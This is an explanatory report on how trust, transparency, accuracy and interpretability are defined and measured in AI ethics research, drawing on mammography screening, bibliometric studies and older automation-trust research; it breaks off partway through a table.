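# Trust and interpretability of AI decisions in AI ethics research

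## What trust, transparency, accuracy and interpretability mean

AI ethics is the study of how people should build, use and govern artificial intelligence. Much of its writing about decisions that AI systems make, or advise people to make, relies on four concepts. Trust is a person's willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions because they expect that party to do what matters to them. Transparency is the availability of information about a system, its data, its makers or its use. Accuracy is the share of a system's outputs that are correct by a stated standard, on stated data. The trained program at the core of an AI system is called a model, and interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model reaches its outputs.

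All four words apply to a decision made in breast cancer screening. In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, a commercial AI system scored the mammograms (breast X-rays) of about half the women from 1 to 10 for cancer risk, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. One radiologist read each mammogram that scored 1 to 9, and two read each mammogram that scored 10.

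Suppose a radiologist sees nothing wrong in an image that an AI system has scored 10. Accuracy is how often such a score turns out to be right, which can be measured from records of past patients. Transparency concerns what the manufacturer has published about the women whose images it used for training and testing. Interpretability concerns which features of this image produced the score. Trust is the radiologist's willingness to recall the woman for a biopsy because of the score, knowing that a wrong recall frightens a healthy person and a missed tumour can kill. A system that does well on one of these may not do well on the others. For example, a very accurate system can come from a company that publishes nothing.

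Such decisions are now routine. By December 5, 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or approved 1,357 medical devices that use AI, more than three quarters of them for radiology, according to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*.

### Classifiers

The scoring system in the Swedish trial is a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. Its makers derive the sorting rules from a large set of mammograms for which a biopsy or the following years showed whether the patient had cancer, instead of writing the rules by hand. Training gradually adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match these known answers as often as possible. A neural network, the usual kind of model for images, can have millions of these numbers. It uses them to calculate a score from the brightness of the pixels in a new mammogram,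 through multiplication and addition, and people choose the cut-off that turns the score into a category.

The makers can print every one of those numbers and still be unable to say why a certain image scored 10, because no single number stands for a ragged edge or a cluster of calcium specks and the score depends on all the numbers together. Researchers call a model like this a black box. It learns correlations in training, some of which fail outside the training data. Fehr, Citro and colleagues (2024), in *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, give the example of a program that predicts skin cancer from photographs of moles. If most of the training photographs showed white skin, its predictions may be wrong for dark skin. Some classifiers are much easier to follow, such as a small decision tree, which is a short chain of yes-or-no questions that a person can work through by hand. *Evolutionary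 Computation and Explainable AI* (2024) describes a spectrum from such trees to large neural networks.

### Accuracy and its two kinds of error

If 10 of 1,000 patients are ill, a system that labels all 1,000 healthy is 99% accurate but misses every ill patient.

The single percentage does not distinguish between two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a healthy person the system flags as ill, and a false negative is an ill person it classifies as healthy. The system that calls everyone healthy produces ten false negatives and no false positives. A second system, also invented, finds eight of the ten ill patients but wrongly flags 50 healthy ones.

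| Out of 1,000 patients, 10 of them ill | Calls everyone healthy | Flags 58 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients found | 0 | 8 |
| False negatives | 10 | 2 |
| False positives | 0 | 50 |
| Correct outputs | 990 | 948 |
| Accuracy | 99% | 94.8% |

The second system is less accurate but far more useful. Medical studies therefore usually report two rates: sensitivity, the share of ill people whom a test flags (0% for the first system and 80% for the second), and specificity, the share of healthy people whom it passes (100% and about 95%). The radiologist would also like to know how likely a flagged patient is to be ill, which these two rates alone do not show. Of the 58 people flagged by the second system, only eight are ill, about one in seven. Lowering the cut-off would catch more tumours but also cause more false alarms. How many false alarms to accept for each tumour caught early is a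 value judgement that test data cannot settle.

The Swedish trial also shows, with real patients, that a gain in tumours found can leave almost no trace in overall accuracy. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report a sensitivity of 80.5% with AI support, against 73.8% when two radiologists read every image without it. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Their rates imply roughly seven or eight cancers per 1,000 women, which puts overall accuracy at a little over 98% in both groups. Calling every woman healthy would have been more than 99% accurate. The rates with AI support describe radiologists and software working together, so a buyer could not use them to determine the accuracy of the software alone.

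Any such figure depends on a standard for what counts as correct. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the voluntary framework for managing AI risk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asks for test data that resemble the conditions of real use. It takes its definition of accuracy from an international standard: closeness to "the true values or the values accepted as being true". Accepted values can differ from true ones. In the Swedish trial, a cancer counted as missed if a doctor diagnosed it before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one. A tumour that stayed hidden for longer would count as a correct all-clear.

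### Transparency and interpretability

Transparency concerns what people disclose, and an outsider can check it. Fehr and colleagues assessed 14 AI products for radiology that were on sale in Europe in January 2023. They drew up 55 questions from existing guidelines and searched vendors' websites, open-access papers and a European device database for answers, giving a full point for complete information and half a point for partial information. The products scored between 6.4% and 60.9%, with a median of 29.1%. The team found some description of the inputs and outputs for all 14 products, performance results for ten, where the training data came from for five, and any information about potential harm for one. One author did the scoring, and the team spent no more than ten minutes on each vendor's website, so some of the missing answers may exist in places where a doctor would be unlikely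 to look.

A perfect score on such a test would not answer the radiologist's question about the image. A company could publish its code, its training images and the millions of numbers in its network, and still nobody would know why this mammogram got a 10. Conversely, a hospital could keep secret a five-question checklist that any nurse would understand at a glance. NIST also separates transparency from accuracy. It notes that a transparent system may well be inaccurate, although outsiders will struggle to find out whether an opaque one is any better. Some sources blur transparency and interpretability. *A Comprehensive Guide to Explainable AI* (2024) defines transparency as the openness of a model's structure and data, but then cites decision trees as "transparent models", where the word means something closer to "easy to follow".

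Interpretability is harder to measure because it depends on who is trying to understand the model. A statistician may easily follow a model that a surgeon cannot follow at all. Researchers have not yet agreed on an exact technical definition.

The term "explainability" adds to the confusion because sources that distinguish it from interpretability do so in different ways. *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI* calls a model interpretable if a person can follow its reasoning without help, and explainable if some method can give useful insight into its decisions even when the full logic is too complex to trace. NIST's framework uses "explainability" for how a system made a decision and "interpretability" for why. Its earlier draft, NIST (2021), instead tied explainability to whether people can easily understand a model's operations, and interpretability to whether they can use its output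 to make a meaningful decision. Probasco, Toney and Curlee (2023) point out in *The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI* that Amazon's definitions nearly reverse those in the NIST framework.

Others treat the two terms as interchangeable. Seven of the 15 practitioners and researchers interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) agreed that they are. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) explains the distinction with some care and then drops it, "as is commonly practiced in the literature". The disagreement has continued through a decade of surveys, and Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, still finds authors on both sides.

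From here on, "interpretability" is the general term for how well a person can understand a model. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a decision that a separate method produces afterwards, without changing the model. Its faithfulness is how closely it reflects the process that produced the output. This report uses "explainability" only where a law or an author does, and "explainable AI" (XAI) only as the name of the research field.

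### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

In everyday speech, a radiologist who acts on an AI system's score "trusts" it. Researchers who study trust distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is acting on the system's output.

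Lee and See place trust and reliance in a sequence borrowed from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour when circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent trust from leading to reliance. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, find that using it takes more effort than it saves, or feel surer of their own skill. The reverse also happens. A radiologist who recalls every woman with a score of 10 because hospital rules require it is relying on the system with little or no trust. Benk, Kerstan and colleagues (2023) call this "reliance without trust" in *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI*.

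The management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman published the most widely used definition of trust in 1995. They define it as a willingness to be vulnerable, which sounds more like an intention than an attitude. *Trust Us* combines the two accounts: a person forms the intention by weighing the attitude against the risk they perceive. Whether trust is an attitude or an intention, it is a state of mind, separate from what the person then does.

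Mixing up trust and reliance has made experimental results hard to compare. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, compare two experiments from 2019 that both claimed to measure trust. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine with the help of an AI's predictions. Showing them explanations raised "trust", meaning the percentage of predictions they followed. In the other, people tried to make sense of an algorithm for university admissions, and explanations made no difference to their trust as measured by a questionnaire. Both results could be true of the same people, because the first experiment measured reliance and the second measured an attitude.

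Trustworthiness consists of the properties of a system, or of those who run it, that would justify trust. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) tie it to a "contract", meaning a particular thing a user expects a model to do. A model can be trustworthy for spotting tumours but not for treating two groups of patients alike. Users may trust a system more or less than its trustworthiness justifies. Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted only when the model's trustworthiness causes it, and they propose testing this by making the model worse and seeing whether people's trust falls. If a radiologist trusts the system because its screen looks expensive, putting a worse model behind the same screen will not change that trust, so it was unwarranted even if the original model was good. Trust that matches what a system can do is called calibrated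 trust, an idea from older research on automation.

On their account, a user who risks nothing has nothing to trust the system with, so asking volunteers whether they trust an AI on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness. Researchers have not always distinguished the two. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 43 papers from two leading AI ethics conferences and found that they used "trustworthiness" for both a system's actual properties and users' impressions of them. Some papers measured it with rating scales or by how often people agreed with the AI. These methods capture what users think and do, but not whether the system deserves their trust.

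Philosophers dispute whether anyone can trust a machine at all. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) observes that there is broad agreement that people rely on artefacts, but no such agreement that they trust them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* illustrates the difference with an alarm clock, whose owner may feel disappointed but hardly betrayed when it breaks. For the philosopher Annette Baier, trust differs from mere reliance because the truster counts on the other party's goodwill. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) argues that if trust requires such motives, AI systems do not look like proper objects of it. The philosophers Simion and Kelp disagree. They argue that artefacts have functions, that functions bring norms with them, and that a device disposed to meet those norms is trustworthy in the full sense. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) replies that a tool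 does not have the kind of commitments or obligations that trustworthiness requires.

The psychological definition describes only the radiologist's state of mind, so it can be used without deciding whether the machine has one. Jacovi and colleagues call it trust when the user credits the system with something like intentions, and reliance when the user does not. By that rule, a radiologist who treats the 10 like a thermometer reading is relying on it, and one who treats it like a colleague's opinion may be trusting it.

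## How the four words spread through AI ethics writing, 2014 to 2026

Most evidence on the rise of these four words comes from bibliometric studies, which statistically analyze the keywords, citations and other records of publications. These studies consistently show that writing about trust, transparency and interpretability grew quickly from about 2017. Its share of AI ethics writing is much less certain, because researchers have counted different things in different collections of text, and few set out to count these words in particular.

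### Ways of counting

The simplest measure is keyword frequency, the number of papers whose authors list a given word as a keyword. A researcher can also count words in titles, abstracts or full texts. Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018), in *On Quantifying and Understanding the Role of Ethics in AI Research*, looked for ethics words in the titles of 110,108 papers from leading computing conferences and journals. Where they also had the abstracts, an ethics word in the abstract appeared in the title only 11.5% of the time. Counting titles alone therefore misses most of what a count of abstracts would find.

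Benk and colleagues mapped which keywords appeared together in 1,156 studies that measured people's trust in AI. In this kind of map, software links words that appear in the same document, with a stronger line the more documents they share, and groups words that often appear together. "Interpretability", "explainable AI" and "trust calibration" fell into a group about people making decisions with an algorithm's help. Other groups concerned robots, machines that work alongside people (such as self-driving cars), and consumer products such as chatbots. The keywords about decisions were more recent on average than those about robots.

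Burst detection looks for a word whose frequency jumps above its base rate and stays there for some years. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg published the usual method in 2002. For each year, it asks whether the word is still at its ordinary rate p, which is its share of papers over the whole period, or has moved to a higher rate q, for example twice as high. If k of that year's n papers use the word, the higher rate fits the count better by

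k ln(q/p) + (n − k) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

Suppose a word normally appears in 1% of papers, but one year it appears in 20 out of 1,000. With q at 2%, the gain is about 3.9. The algorithm declares a burst when the gain over a run of years exceeds a fixed penalty for switching to the higher rate, and the strength of the burst is the total gain over those years. Strength therefore grows with the number of papers, the length of the burst and the size of the jump. A word never bursts if it appears in the same share of papers every year, even if that share is large.

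### Rare keywords in early papers

For *The Key Concepts of Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Vakkuri and Abrahamsson searched five databases in March 2018 for papers on AI and ethics and got 1,062 results. They removed duplicates, papers from before 2012, articles from outside scholarly journals and papers without author keywords, among others. The remaining 83 papers had 324 different keywords, 37 of which appeared in at least two papers.

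Of the 37 keywords, "machine ethics" was the most common, with 16 papers, followed by "robotics" with 11. Much of the rest of the list concerned whether a machine could be a moral agent, have free will or be conscious. "Trust" appeared in two papers, as did "superintelligence" and "personhood". Transparency, accuracy and interpretability were not on the list. Vakkuri and Abrahamsson noted that recent books on AI ethics discussed bias, fairness and transparency, which the keywords hardly covered.

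Eighty-three papers is a small sample, and the search may have missed others. No branch of AI, such as machine learning, was on the list either. The two researchers suspected that people were debating the ethics of each branch under its own name, where a search for "artificial intelligence" would not find them. Authors also used different terms for the same thing. Seven of the papers concerned cars that drive themselves, but three called them "self-driving cars", two "driverless cars" and two "autonomous vehicles", so a fairly popular topic shows up as three minor ones. The count could have understated "trust" in the same way.

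Prates and colleagues found a similar pattern when they counted ethics words in the titles of papers at the leading AI conferences. The average never exceeded about 0.012 per title, or roughly one for every 80 papers. Their list of 28 words included "accountability", "privacy", "morality" and "unemployment", but not "trust", "transparency", "accuracy" or "interpretability", even though they write elsewhere that better transparency and interpretability would help society accept AI. Their figures therefore show how little attention the main conferences gave to ethics in general, but not how often these four words appeared.

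### Transparency in the guidelines

Transparency became prominent earlier in ethics guidelines, the lists of principles that governments, companies and other bodies began to publish in large numbers in the second half of the 2010s. Anna Jobin and two colleagues made one of the first systematic counts of these principles in 2019, using 84 documents. *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) reports that 86% of those documents called for transparency, 81% for justice, 71% each for avoiding harm and for responsibility, and 56% for privacy. Trust was among the 11 principles Jobin's team identified, but not among the five most common.

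Transparency did not rank first in every count. Corrêa and colleagues also summarize a smaller count by Thilo Hagendorff, in which 68% of the documents mentioned transparency, against 77% each for accountability, privacy and justice. Jessica Fjeld and colleagues examined 36 documents and found transparency and explainability, counted together, in 94% of them, privacy and accountability each in 97%, and fairness in all 36. Transparency was one of a few principles that most guidelines included, and its rank depended on which documents the researchers chose.

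Corrêa and colleagues then assembled a larger collection of 200 documents from 37 countries, in five languages. They started from two public inventories of guidelines and added documents they found through web searches. Each team member read a share of the documents and recorded the principles in them, and one person then reviewed everyone's work to make the coding consistent.

In their collection, the most cited principles in 2014 were fairness, reliability and dignity, and transparency was not in the top ten. Accountability, beneficence and privacy drew more attention in 2016, and accountability led in 2017. Transparency came first in 2018, when 61 of the 200 documents appeared. Corrêa and colleagues suggest that news events such as the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data may explain some of these shifts, but they did not test the idea.

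The rise from outside the top ten to first place is less precise than it sounds. The years 2017 to 2019 account for 129 of the documents, so the ranking for 2014 probably rests on very few. The ranking also uses merged categories. The category that came first in 2018, "transparency/explainability/auditability", would include both guidelines on making algorithms understandable and guidelines on opening company records to inspection. The team grouped trustworthiness with reliability, safety and security, and none of the 17 categories is named after accuracy. The collection is also mostly Western, with 58 documents from the United States and 24 from the United Kingdom, compared with 11 from China and one from all of Africa. The team could not read Chinese, which explains some of the imbalance.

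Academic writing on AI ethics grew over the same years. Corrêa and colleagues cite a fivefold increase in publications since 2014, a figure from Stanford University's annual AI Index report. They add that algorithmic fairness had by then moved from universities into companies' own research.

### The growth in research papers

The largest count of papers comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In *Who Cares About Trust?*, Toney and Probasco (2023) looked for research on "trustworthy AI", an umbrella term for systems with qualities such as safety, fairness and reliability. They searched the titles and abstracts of AI papers from 2010 to 2021 for 13 words from NIST's framework, including trust, transparency and interpretability. They found at least one of the words in 322,209 papers, 14% of the total. According to the summary of a companion study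 by CSET, the number of such papers had grown faster than AI research as a whole over the previous five years.

The 13 words include "reliability", "safety" and "security", which engineers have always used, so the total cannot show how many papers were about trust or transparency. Toney and Probasco's second method is more informative. They used an existing map of science that groups papers into clusters based on citations between them, and picked out the 18 AI clusters in which at least a quarter of the papers used one of the words. A cluster on explainable AI began to grow quickly around 2017. As it grew, the share of its papers that used one of the 13 words rose from 42% to 63%.

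They also counted how many clusters contained at least one AI paper with a given word.

| Word | Clusters containing an AI paper with the word |
|---|---|
| Reliability | 15,103 |
| Safety | 9,120 |
| Interpretability | 4,070 |
| Trust | 3,823 |
| Transparency | 1,867 |
| Explainability | 1,802 |
| Accountability | 608 |

Toney and Probasco take these figures as a sign that nearly all AI researchers measure reliability, whereas particular groups focus on interpretability and transparency. Interpretability was the most frequent of the 13 words in at least one of the 18 clusters. Neither trust nor transparency was the most frequent in any cluster, so although people in many areas mention trust, it does not seem to have a research area of its own.

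Benk and colleagues searched five databases for studies from 2000 to 2023 and got 15,144 results. They included only studies that measured real participants' trust in an AI system, and excluded those that measured only reliance or trust in the company behind the system. After screening titles and abstracts and then reading 1,478 papers in full, they kept 1,156. The number of these papers per year rose steadily from 2011 to 2018 and jumped in 2021, and growth then slowed in 2022 and 2023.

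Use of the phrase "trust in AI" grew faster than the number of studies. The same team searched Google Scholar for the phrase and found 157 results for the years up to 2017, 1,140 for 2018 to 2020 and 7,310 for 2021 to 2023. Google Scholar returns anything that contains the phrase, so these figures include many papers that mention trust in AI only in passing.

Most of this work took place outside AI ethics. Computing, robotics and engineering produced 57.8% of the 1,156 studies, while law, public policy and administration produced eight studies. The team's list of 17 research areas includes neither ethics nor philosophy. But the studies draw on some of the same sources as the ethics literature. A quarter of them cite Lee and See's 2004 paper on trust in automation. Few cited Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's definition of trust before 2012, but by 2021 it had become their third most cited work.

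*"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016) introduced a method for explaining a model's individual predictions. Toney and Probasco found 4,364 references to it from papers in their 18 clusters, more than to any other work. It also heads Benk and colleagues' list, with 9,120 citations by May 2023, compared with 700 for the second paper. Its title presents trust as the reason for wanting explanations, but according to Benk and colleagues, the paper never defines the word.

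Of the 128 most cited studies in Benk and colleagues' collection, 56 used no theory of trust, and only six derived their hypotheses from one. Benk and colleagues ask whether "trust" is "simply a convenient word". If so, some of the growth in trust research reflects wider use of the word, and researchers might have given the same experiments another name ten years earlier.

### Language models

ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model (a program trained to produce text), came out in November 2022 and brought many new authors into the field. For *Mapping Trustworthiness in Large Language Models* (2025), Siqueira de Cerqueira, Xi and colleagues searched the Web of Science, a large database of academic publications, for work on language models or generative AI that also contained a word beginning with "trust" or "ethic". After they discarded records in which "LLM" was an author's abbreviation,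 2,006 publications remained. The number per year rose from three in 2019 to 1,434 in 2024.

Very little of that increase came from papers about trust. Only 68 of the 2,006 publications (3.4%) had a word beginning with "trust" in the abstract. Most of the rest must have entered the collection through "ethic". Yet "trust" is one of the largest terms in the researchers' word cloud of keywords, possibly because the Web of Science adds keywords to each paper from the titles of the works that paper cites. A paper on chatbots in schools could therefore get the keyword "trust" without discussing trust.

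The team found a definition of trust or trustworthiness, often only implied, in 18 of the 68 papers. Six of the 18 built on Mayer, Davis and Schoorman. The definitions linked trustworthiness most often to transparency (12 times), followed by explainability and reliability (nine each). Accuracy was not in the top ten.

Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues also traced how topics changed from one period to the next. In their analysis, "responsible AI" in 2023 and 2024 gave way to "trustworthiness" in 2025. They regard this as rebranding, in which newcomers attracted by the excitement over language models propose another set of principles under a new name. The suspicion is reasonable, but the evidence is weak because they collected their data on February 21, 2025, and their last period therefore consists of 213 papers from less than two months.

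### Two ethics conferences

The counts so far show little about how AI ethics researchers use these words. Mehrotra and colleagues examined this in papers from the field's two main conferences, the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) and the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), both of which began in 2018. They found 241 papers with the word "trustworthiness" in the full text and kept 235 after removing six extended abstracts.

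Most of the 235 papers did not really study trustworthiness, and only 43 met the team's criteria. To be kept, a paper had to contribute to understanding whether an algorithmic system is trustworthy, and it had to measure trustworthiness, draw conclusions about it or discuss it at length. The team left out literature reviews and papers that called for trustworthy AI without defining, measuring or modelling it. Applying these criteria took some judgement. When three of the researchers separately coded a quarter of the papers, their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.91 after about two months of discussion.

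In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (March 2026), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted 1,770 papers in the two conferences' proceedings up to July 2025. So about 14% of the papers contain the word "trustworthiness" somewhere, and about 2% make a contribution to the subject that Mehrotra and colleagues accepted.

Mehrotra and colleagues compared the 43 papers with an international standard that lists the dimensions of trustworthiness, to see what authors think it consists of. Transparency appeared in 21 papers, and accountability and explainability in 12 each. Reliability and safety appeared in only three each, which is odd because an engineer would probably associate trustworthiness with both. The team also used a program to group all 235 papers by similarity of wording, which produced four topics: transparency and accountability (85 papers), explanations (72), fairness and bias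 (49), and ethics and norms (29). Papers on explanations and on accountability had recently become more common, and papers on ethics and norms less so.

The main reasons for studying trustworthiness were trust itself and outside pressure. Mehrotra and colleagues' table of motives, where a paper can appear more than once, lists 24 papers under trust, 22 under regulations and guidelines, and three under accuracy. The guidelines of the late 2010s had evidently become a reason to write papers, and the team worries that researchers now treat the requirements as a checklist. The team concedes that companies often fund this kind of work because the law requires it.

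Most seriously, Mehrotra and colleagues found no explicit attempt at verification or validation in 34 of the 43 papers. Verification means producing objective evidence that a system has the qualities claimed for it, and validation means confirming this under real conditions of use. (Their discussion puts the share at "nearly half", but the figure of 34 matches their account of the nine exceptions.) Five of the nine used surveys, which record only people's opinions. The team blames a shortage of realistic data and too little cooperation between disciplines. Some of the 34 are conceptual papers with no system to test, so not all 34 skipped a test they could have run. Still, a reader who goes to these conferences for evidence that a system deserves trust will find very little.

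### How prominent the words are

Trust, transparency and interpretability are far more common in writing about AI than they were in 2014, but the broadest count of AI ethics research suggests that they do not dominate that field. *Charting the Landscape of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (Qiu, Cheng and Huang, 2025) covers 6,084 journal articles from 2015 to 2025 whose titles, abstracts or keywords mentioned both artificial intelligence and ethics. None of the four words is among the 20 most frequent keywords, which include "machine learning" (382 uses), "big data" (184), "health" (119) and "higher education" (97), and end with "large language models" (86). If 86 uses was the cutoff, each of the four words was a keyword in fewer than one article in 70.

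This probably makes the ideas look rarer than they are. Artificial intelligence takes up three of the 20 places, as "artificial intelligence", "AI" and "artificial intelligence (AI)". "Trust", "trustworthy AI" and "trust in AI" would also count separately, and might all miss the list. Authors also choose only a few keywords, and someone who writes about transparency in radiology may well choose "radiology" instead. But these limits apply to every topic, and health and education still made the list.

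The bursts show a similar pattern. Qiu and colleagues found a burst for transparency in 2022 and 2023 with a strength of 3.55, close to the 3.62 that accountability and algorithmic bias each reached in the same two years. The bursts for "big data" (16.65, from 2018 to 2022) and "machine ethics" (9.59, from 2017 to 2022) were much stronger, partly because they lasted longer and strength adds up over the years. Few people would now call "big data" a central concept of AI ethics, but its burst still averaged about 3.3 a year, nearly double the 1.8 for transparency.

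Transparency ranked first in the guidelines in 2018, but surprisingly, its burst in these articles began only in 2022. Qiu and colleagues interpret the late burst as part of a turn from theory towards systems that outsiders can audit. It may simply reflect their decision to search only journal articles, which are often slower to publish. That restriction probably excluded papers from AIES and FAccT, so their data would omit a 2019 FAccT paper on transparency but include a journal article that took up the same idea three years later.

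Accuracy differs from the other three words. Mehrotra and colleagues found that it was one of the most frequent terms in the full text of their 43 papers but rarely the reason they were written. Corrêa and colleagues give it no category of its own among their principles, and Toney and Probasco did not search for it. The most likely explanation is the one CSET gives for reliability and robustness, which is that AI researchers expect to see such measures in any paper. An author who reports that a classifier is 94% accurate is describing a result, and would rarely think of "accuracy" as an ethical theme or choose it as a keyword. Although a wrong diagnosis does more direct harm than an unexplained one, this habit keeps accuracy out of the statistics on AI ethics.

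Much also depends on what the researchers searched for in the first place.

| Count | Search terms | Which of the four words they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Vakkuri and Abrahamsson | Artificial intelligence and ethics | None |
| Prates and colleagues | 28 ethics words | None |
| Toney and Probasco | 13 words for trustworthy AI | Trust, transparency, interpretability |
| Benk and colleagues | Terms for AI, trust and measurement | Trust |
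| Qiu and colleagues | Artificial intelligence and ethics | None |
| Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues | Language models with trust or ethics | Trust |
| Mehrotra and colleagues | Trustworthiness | Trust, in the form "trustworthiness" |

A search for "trust" finds papers about trust, so it can show that their number grows each year but not that they are more prominent than papers about privacy or jobs. The two searches for AI and ethics in general test prominence more fairly. One found "trust" in two of 83 papers, and none of the four words was in the other's top 20. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh included every paper from AIES and FAccT without searching for words. One of them read all 1,770 titles and abstracts and assigned each paper up to three kinds of risk. The largest category by far was discrimination, exclusion and toxic content, and the most common risk within it was bias in automated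 decisions.

Word counts also combine different meanings of the same word. CSET examined the most cited papers from 2021 and found researchers evenly split between using "bias" to mean unfair discrimination and using it to mean a technical component of an algorithm. "Safety" appeared in papers on using AI to check whether cyclists wear helmets, and "security" in papers on food security. Researchers used "interpretability", "explainability" and "transparency" more consistently, mostly in work on explainable AI.

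Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared their ethics papers with 1,780 papers on AI safety, a field concerned mainly with preventing AI systems from failing, being misused or escaping human control. Lack of interpretability was a prominent risk in both groups. In the ethics papers, it usually meant that a person affected by an automated decision got no explanation, or got one that didn't help them challenge or change the outcome, whereas in the safety papers it usually meant that engineers couldn't see inside a model well enough to monitor and control it.

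## Research on trust in automation before 2015

The accounts of trust that AI researchers cite most often come from two older fields, management research and the study of people who operate automated machines. Both started from the practical problem of how far people should depend on other people or machines they cannot check. A manager cannot watch every employee, and an operator cannot fully understand a complicated machine.

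### Ability, benevolence and integrity

In the early 1990s, many American companies were letting teams run themselves, which left managers with less direct control. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, expected trust to take the place of supervision. They defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party".

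That condition separates trust from cooperation. An employee may cooperate with a colleague they distrust if a powerful manager would punish any betrayal. Predictability is not enough for trust either. A boss who always punishes employees for bringing bad news is predictable, so employees keep bad news to themselves.

Mayer and colleagues reviewed more than 20 earlier accounts of why people trust each other and reduced the grounds for trust to ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in a particular area, so a company may trust a good analyst with its figures but not with its most important customer. Benevolence is the trusted party's wish to do the truster good, apart from any profit motive. Integrity means keeping to principles that the truster finds acceptable, so most people would not say that someone who consistently pursues profit at any cost has integrity.

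Mayer and colleagues' main example is an employee with a possible mentor. A mentor who knows the company well is able to help, but may not want to. A skilled and honest mentor with no attachment to the employee might hear about the employee's mistake and use the information for the company's benefit. A kind mentor with poor judgement might tell the wrong person about it and damage the employee's career. A lack of ability, benevolence or integrity can therefore undermine trust. Mayer and colleagues expected integrity to matter most early in a relationship, when the employee can ask others about the mentor's reputation, and benevolence to matter more as the two get to know each other. They offered these ideas as propositions to be tested.

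### Misuse and disuse

Researchers who studied pilots and plant operators were more concerned with what people did with their machines. In 1997, the psychologist Parasuraman and Riley, a researcher at the technology company Honeywell, distinguished between the use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. Use is an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, and disuse is neglecting or underusing it. Designers and managers commit abuse when they automate a job without enough thought for how people will perform afterwards and leave the operator with whatever the machine does not do. Abuse can lead operators into both misuse and disuse.

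The grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty is a case of misuse. On June 10, 1995, the ship ran aground near Nantucket, Massachusetts, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. None of the 1,509 people on board died or was injured, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

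The antenna cable of the ship's GPS receiver had separated 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its speed and heading. The autopilot was not programmed to detect the switch, and it stopped correcting for wind and current. The ship drifted off course for about a day, and the crew did not intervene. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997) lists the officers' overreliance on the automated bridge first in its statement of the probable cause. The autopilot's design was arguably a case of abuse, since it left the officers to notice a failure that nothing on the bridge was correcting.

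Disuse of automation often begins with false alarms. Parasuraman and Riley observe that designers frequently set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. Suppose an alarm catches every fault and goes off wrongly in 1% of fault-free hours. If a fault occurs once in 1,000 hours, operators will hear about ten false alarms for every real one, and may well start to ignore all alarms.

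On January 4, 1987, a freight train passed a stop signal at Chase, Maryland, and ran onto the track of an Amtrak passenger train travelling at over 120 mph. Sixteen people died in the crash. Signals in the freight locomotive's cab should have repeated those beside the track, with a whistle to alert the crew, but someone had muted the whistle. The NTSB's *Rear-end Collision of Amtrak Passenger Train 94* (1988) lists the muted whistle only as a contributing factor. It gives the probable cause as the engineer's impairment from marijuana, together with the lack of backup devices that would have stopped the train automatically.

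Whether people rely on a machine too much (misuse) or too little (disuse) may depend on when they see its advice. In *A Framework of Automation Use*, Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001) compare experiments in which participants looked for a camouflaged soldier in about 200 photographs, each shown for three quarters of a second. In one experiment, participants saw a program's answer before giving their own. They were wrong 27% of the time when the program was wrong and 13% of the time when it was right, which Dzindolet and colleagues interpret as misuse. In other experiments, participants saw the program's answer only after giving their own. At the end, they could earn 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer in ten random trials, and chose whether to be paid for their own answers or the program's. Even among those who had learned that the program was far more accurate, 81%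 chose their own.

The second result is more convincing. Anyone who gives a program's advice some weight will make more mistakes when the program is wrong, even if following the advice is the best policy. The first pair of figures therefore shows that the advice influenced people, but not that they followed it too often.

### Performance, process and purpose

Most experiments on operators' trust used simplified simulations of industrial plants. In the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray had people run a simulated orange juice pasteurization plant for two hours a day over three days. Participants could operate each of three subsystems by hand or leave it to an automatic controller, and one subsystem occasionally failed. Lee and Moray concluded that trust in automation depends on its performance, process and purpose.

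Lee and See built their 2004 review around the same three grounds and matched them to those of Mayer and colleagues.

| Ground of trust in automation | What the operator wants to know | Ground of trust in people |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | What does it do, and how reliably? | Ability |
| Process | How does it work, and does that suit the situation? | Integrity |
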